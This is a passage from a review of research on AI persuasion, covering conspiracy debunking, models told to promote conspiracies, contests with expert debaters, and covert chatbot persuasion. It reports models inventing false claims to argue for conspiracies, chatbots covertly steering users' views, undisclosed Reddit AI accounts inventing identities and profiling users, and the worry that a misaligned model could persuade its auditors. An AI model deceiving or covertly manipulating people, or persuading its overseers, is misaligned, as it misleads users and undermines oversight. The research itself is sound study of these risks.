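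In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. Compared with a neutral conversation, belief fell by 13.8 points in that case and by 7.9 when participants knew they were talking to an AI. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers had expected the AI label to have an advantage, because health is a sensitive subject.

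Part of that gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and people that suspicious may also be harder to persuade. The excluded people resembled the others in initial belief, age and education, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment, and that they care more about the source when their own health is at stake. Either explanation could be right. Neither experiment supports the theory that models debunk well because people think they are talking to a machine.

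Openly attacking the source does make a model less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 tried to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, among 2,144 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 in this group and by 1.20 among people who saw no warning. The warning therefore cut persuasion by 28%, with an interval from 16% to 40%. Warned participants also wrote more and argued back more during the conversation.

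In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people, without mentioning political parties, that someone can instruct a model to persuade and that it may then present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and a range of other political questions, this warning of a few sentences reduced opinion change by 48%. The absolute reduction was only about 2 points on a 0–100 scale, because opinions did not move much even without the warning. Trust in AI did not fall significantly. Telling people which side the model would take gave no clear extra protection.

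That is a large effect for a paragraph of text, and it is hard to reconcile with *Just the Facts*, where announcing the AI's aim did not clearly weaken debunking. The wording may explain the difference, because the literacy warning also tells people that the information could be one-sided. Or warnings may work better on political opinions, where both sides have a case, than on factual beliefs, where one side has far more evidence. Orchinik and Rand raise this possibility but did not test conspiracy beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment the model was instructed to be truthful, so people who resisted it were mostly resisting sound corrections. An ideal warning would make people sceptical of misleading arguments but leave them open to good ones, and neither team has shown that its warning does this.

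### When the model argues for the conspiracy

If facts persuade people, a model that argues for the truth should be more persuasive than one that argues for a falsehood, because true claims have more evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly gave them a model that argued for or against it. Starting with undecided people avoids comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways.

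The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o then had similar effects, and it tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

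| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

*Average change in belief on the 0–100 scale, before to after the conversation, from Costello and colleagues. Except in the "told to be truthful" row, the models had permission to lie.*

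These are before-and-after changes without a neutral control group, although earlier experiments of this kind found that neutral chats barely move such beliefs. They count against the hopeful conclusion. People cannot easily check a claim during a conversation, so invented facts can persuade them too. In the two GPT-4o experiments without the truthfulness instruction, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. In the first experiment, however, large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. 16% of people then moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

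Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its debunking about as effective as before. The drop occurred partly because, in about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it never really did, and often argued against the theory while laying out the facts. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. A model can mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out context, and a fact-checker who examines each claim separately will find little wrong.

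Even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy. When researchers told it to promote one and allowed it to invent evidence, it complied in only 21% of conversations, and its counterarguments lowered belief by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. Whether truth has an advantage in these conversations therefore depends heavily on what companies train their models to refuse, and much less on whether people notice they are being misled.

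The damage was reversible, at least in the short run. After the final ratings, the researchers told misled participants what had happened, and a second conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10. But the correction came in the same session, with an admission of deceit. People misled by a chatbot in ordinary life would have to find a correction themselves, possibly months later.

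Costello and colleagues found a clearer advantage for truth in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, which used the four newer models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the conspiracy fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok argued for the conspiracy, each raised the share who would post in support by just under 9 percentage points, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they publish than about what they believe. The posts were hypothetical because circulating real ones would have been unethical. Beliefs that people never post about can also still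 affect whether they get vaccinated or vote.

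## Current models against skilled people, and persuasion outside paid studies

Studies up to early 2025 suggested that models and people were, on average, about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared the two directly. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

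The results behind that average varied widely. Chance would not explain about three quarters of the variation, so models probably won under some conditions and lost under others. Five of the 12 comparisons used older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single static message. When the researchers analyzed model, format and subject together, models did about half a standard deviation better against people in conversations than in static messages. But the researchers had only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may fit noise. It also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

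### The contest with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried to give the human side every advantage in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). They have since added a follow-up to the study, which covers four preregistered experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then chatted by text with a human or a model, without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all were instructed to rely on information.

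The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions. One group was selected through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten policy positions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the ordinary workers, the best four persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased with their effectiveness relative to the models.

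| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
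| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of live practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*Points on the 0–100 agreement scale, from Hackenburg and colleagues. Effects are relative to the control group. The lead over coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and the other leads from three experiments pooled.*

The coaching tool let debaters question the model that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. They went from 6.0 points behind to 4.1 behind when compared only with the models in the same experiment.

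No individual did clearly better than the models either. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, about 4 below the models' average. The method used pulls estimates for exceptional individuals towards their group's average, but the conclusion was the same without this adjustment. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the human group.

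Much of the models' advantage came from writing longer replies, faster. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a model that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

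Hackenburg and colleagues see this as support for the idea from the 2025 British study that information density drives persuasion. The handicap cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was.

But the handicap changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the claims. The number of claims also doesn't easily explain the tie. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies only about five per conversation. The handicapped model made more than twice as many and still only tied. The debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim, or to have persuaded them partly in some other way.

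The setting also favored the models. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds could say several times as many aloud. It is an open question whether the models would keep their lead in spoken conversation, or against a persuader the listener already knows and trusts.

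Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants rated their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than the one or two months of earlier studies. A campaign's conversation with a voter in January would apparently have little effect left by November, unless the effects of repeated conversations add up, which the contest did not test.

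### Getting people to act

Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, so the contest's last experiment involved money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers or, in the control group, to a model about something neutral. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group. The canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity, increased it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

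For this task, Claude was instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves. The strategy came from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' April 2026 study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which had 14,779 British adult participants. Models talked to them for about seven minutes in support of one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

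The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. The second figure is an average over eight strategies. Letting the model combine all the other strategies was most effective, at 23.7 points. Supplying information about the issue was least effective, at 16.2 points, although it changed opinions the most.

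The versions of the treatment that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions, and the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. They also compare versions of the treatment rather than individuals, so they do not show that people signed petitions they disagreed with.

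In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A model can apparently get a sympathizer to sign without changing their opinion, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this. Most of the experiments on personalization measured only opinions, so their small gains may not predict how personal data would affect signatures or donations.

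### Persuasion that nobody signed up for

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants. One randomly chosen group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation.

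Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert figure depends both on how often the topic came up and on how persuasive the model was when it did. An average shift of 0.034 would be expected either if the topic came up for roughly one user in ten and covert arguments worked as well as overt conversations, or if it came up for everyone and covert arguments were a tenth as effective. The covert and overt averages alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

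If the problem is that the topic rarely comes up, a determined operator could create more opportunities by having the chatbot raise it or push a line on many topics at once. Those opportunities would help much less if a slanted aside in an answer about something else has little effect. Rarity seems likely to explain a good part of the result, since few people regularly discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot. Being open about the aim probably isn't what made the overt conversation effective. When Costello and colleagues announced that the AI would try to persuade people, belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 9.1 points on the 0–100 scale.

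Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. That inference is fair for chatbots that wait for a topic to come up, but it applies less well to questions that users already bring to a chatbot.

An earlier attempt to study covert persuasion in a natural setting ended in scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 43% of them, the model claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession or a personal history. The Zurich researchers also used other models to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity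 and politics from their past posts.

The forum's users had not consented to the experiment, and its moderators learned of it only after it ended. They objected to the secrecy, the invented identities and the profiling. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. Some users had said the comments changed their minds, but the released data do not show which model or strategy produced each comment, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the profiling helped.

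### The dispute over risk

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that expert-level advocacy is becoming plentiful, and that campaigns and lobbyists could replace hired persuaders with models in text conversations. Influence could then concentrate among those who can afford the best models. Even with equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models argue for. The researchers also see a possible benefit, because small charities and activists could afford persuasion that only larger rivals can buy today. Another worry is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might persuade the people who audit it to change their minds.

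Sceptics reply that arguing well is the easy part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, writes that getting people's attention is difficult and changing their existing views is harder still. Campaign costs support his point about attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Simon reports their estimate that a chatbot persuades a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a saving of only about a quarter to a half, even if the arguing itself costs almost nothing.

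Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group that supported the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Just over 10,000 replied, about 1%. If the assistant had won over 10% of the people who replied, which would be a strong effect, the group would have gained about 1,000 votes, fewer than one for every thousand people it texted.

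Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to a chatbot, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Many people ignore campaign texts whoever writes them, so low reply rates do not show that voters were avoiding AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that use the chatbots for a purpose other than persuasion, to record what voters care about. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting industry expect a revolution, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

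Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls in the midterms. They paid for about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

This is weak evidence. Most of the money went on advertisements, which cannot answer the viewer, so their failure would tell us little about conversations. Polls would already have counted anyone persuaded before the last survey. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertising. Even a real effect could be too small to detect, since one extra vote per thousand people texted is far smaller than a four-point polling error, however persuasive each conversation had been. The results do count against a very large hidden effect, but the reply rates are more direct evidence against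 one. A campaign could get a much better answer by texting a random half of its list and surveying both halves.

The weakness in Tadepalli's other example, foreign influence operations, is that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject attracted much engagement from real audiences. But such a report is less likely to include an operation that passed as genuine.

Scarce attention also limits some persuaders much more than others. A campaign has to interrupt people, but chatbot companies don't need to win anyone's attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Unlike the voters who ignored a text, auditors read what a model writes as part of their job. The contest with expert persuaders is therefore more relevant to them than the Wisconsin election, though an auditor who expects deception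 and can check claims is harder to persuade than a paid participant. The participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite changes on persuasion in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities each company monitors. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion, which its original 2023 Preparedness Framework had listed. It left the problem to investigations of misuse and to its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes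 situations, causing severe harm. Because that threshold depends on harm as well as skill in argument, a lead of about five points over champion debaters doesn't establish that a model has crossed it.
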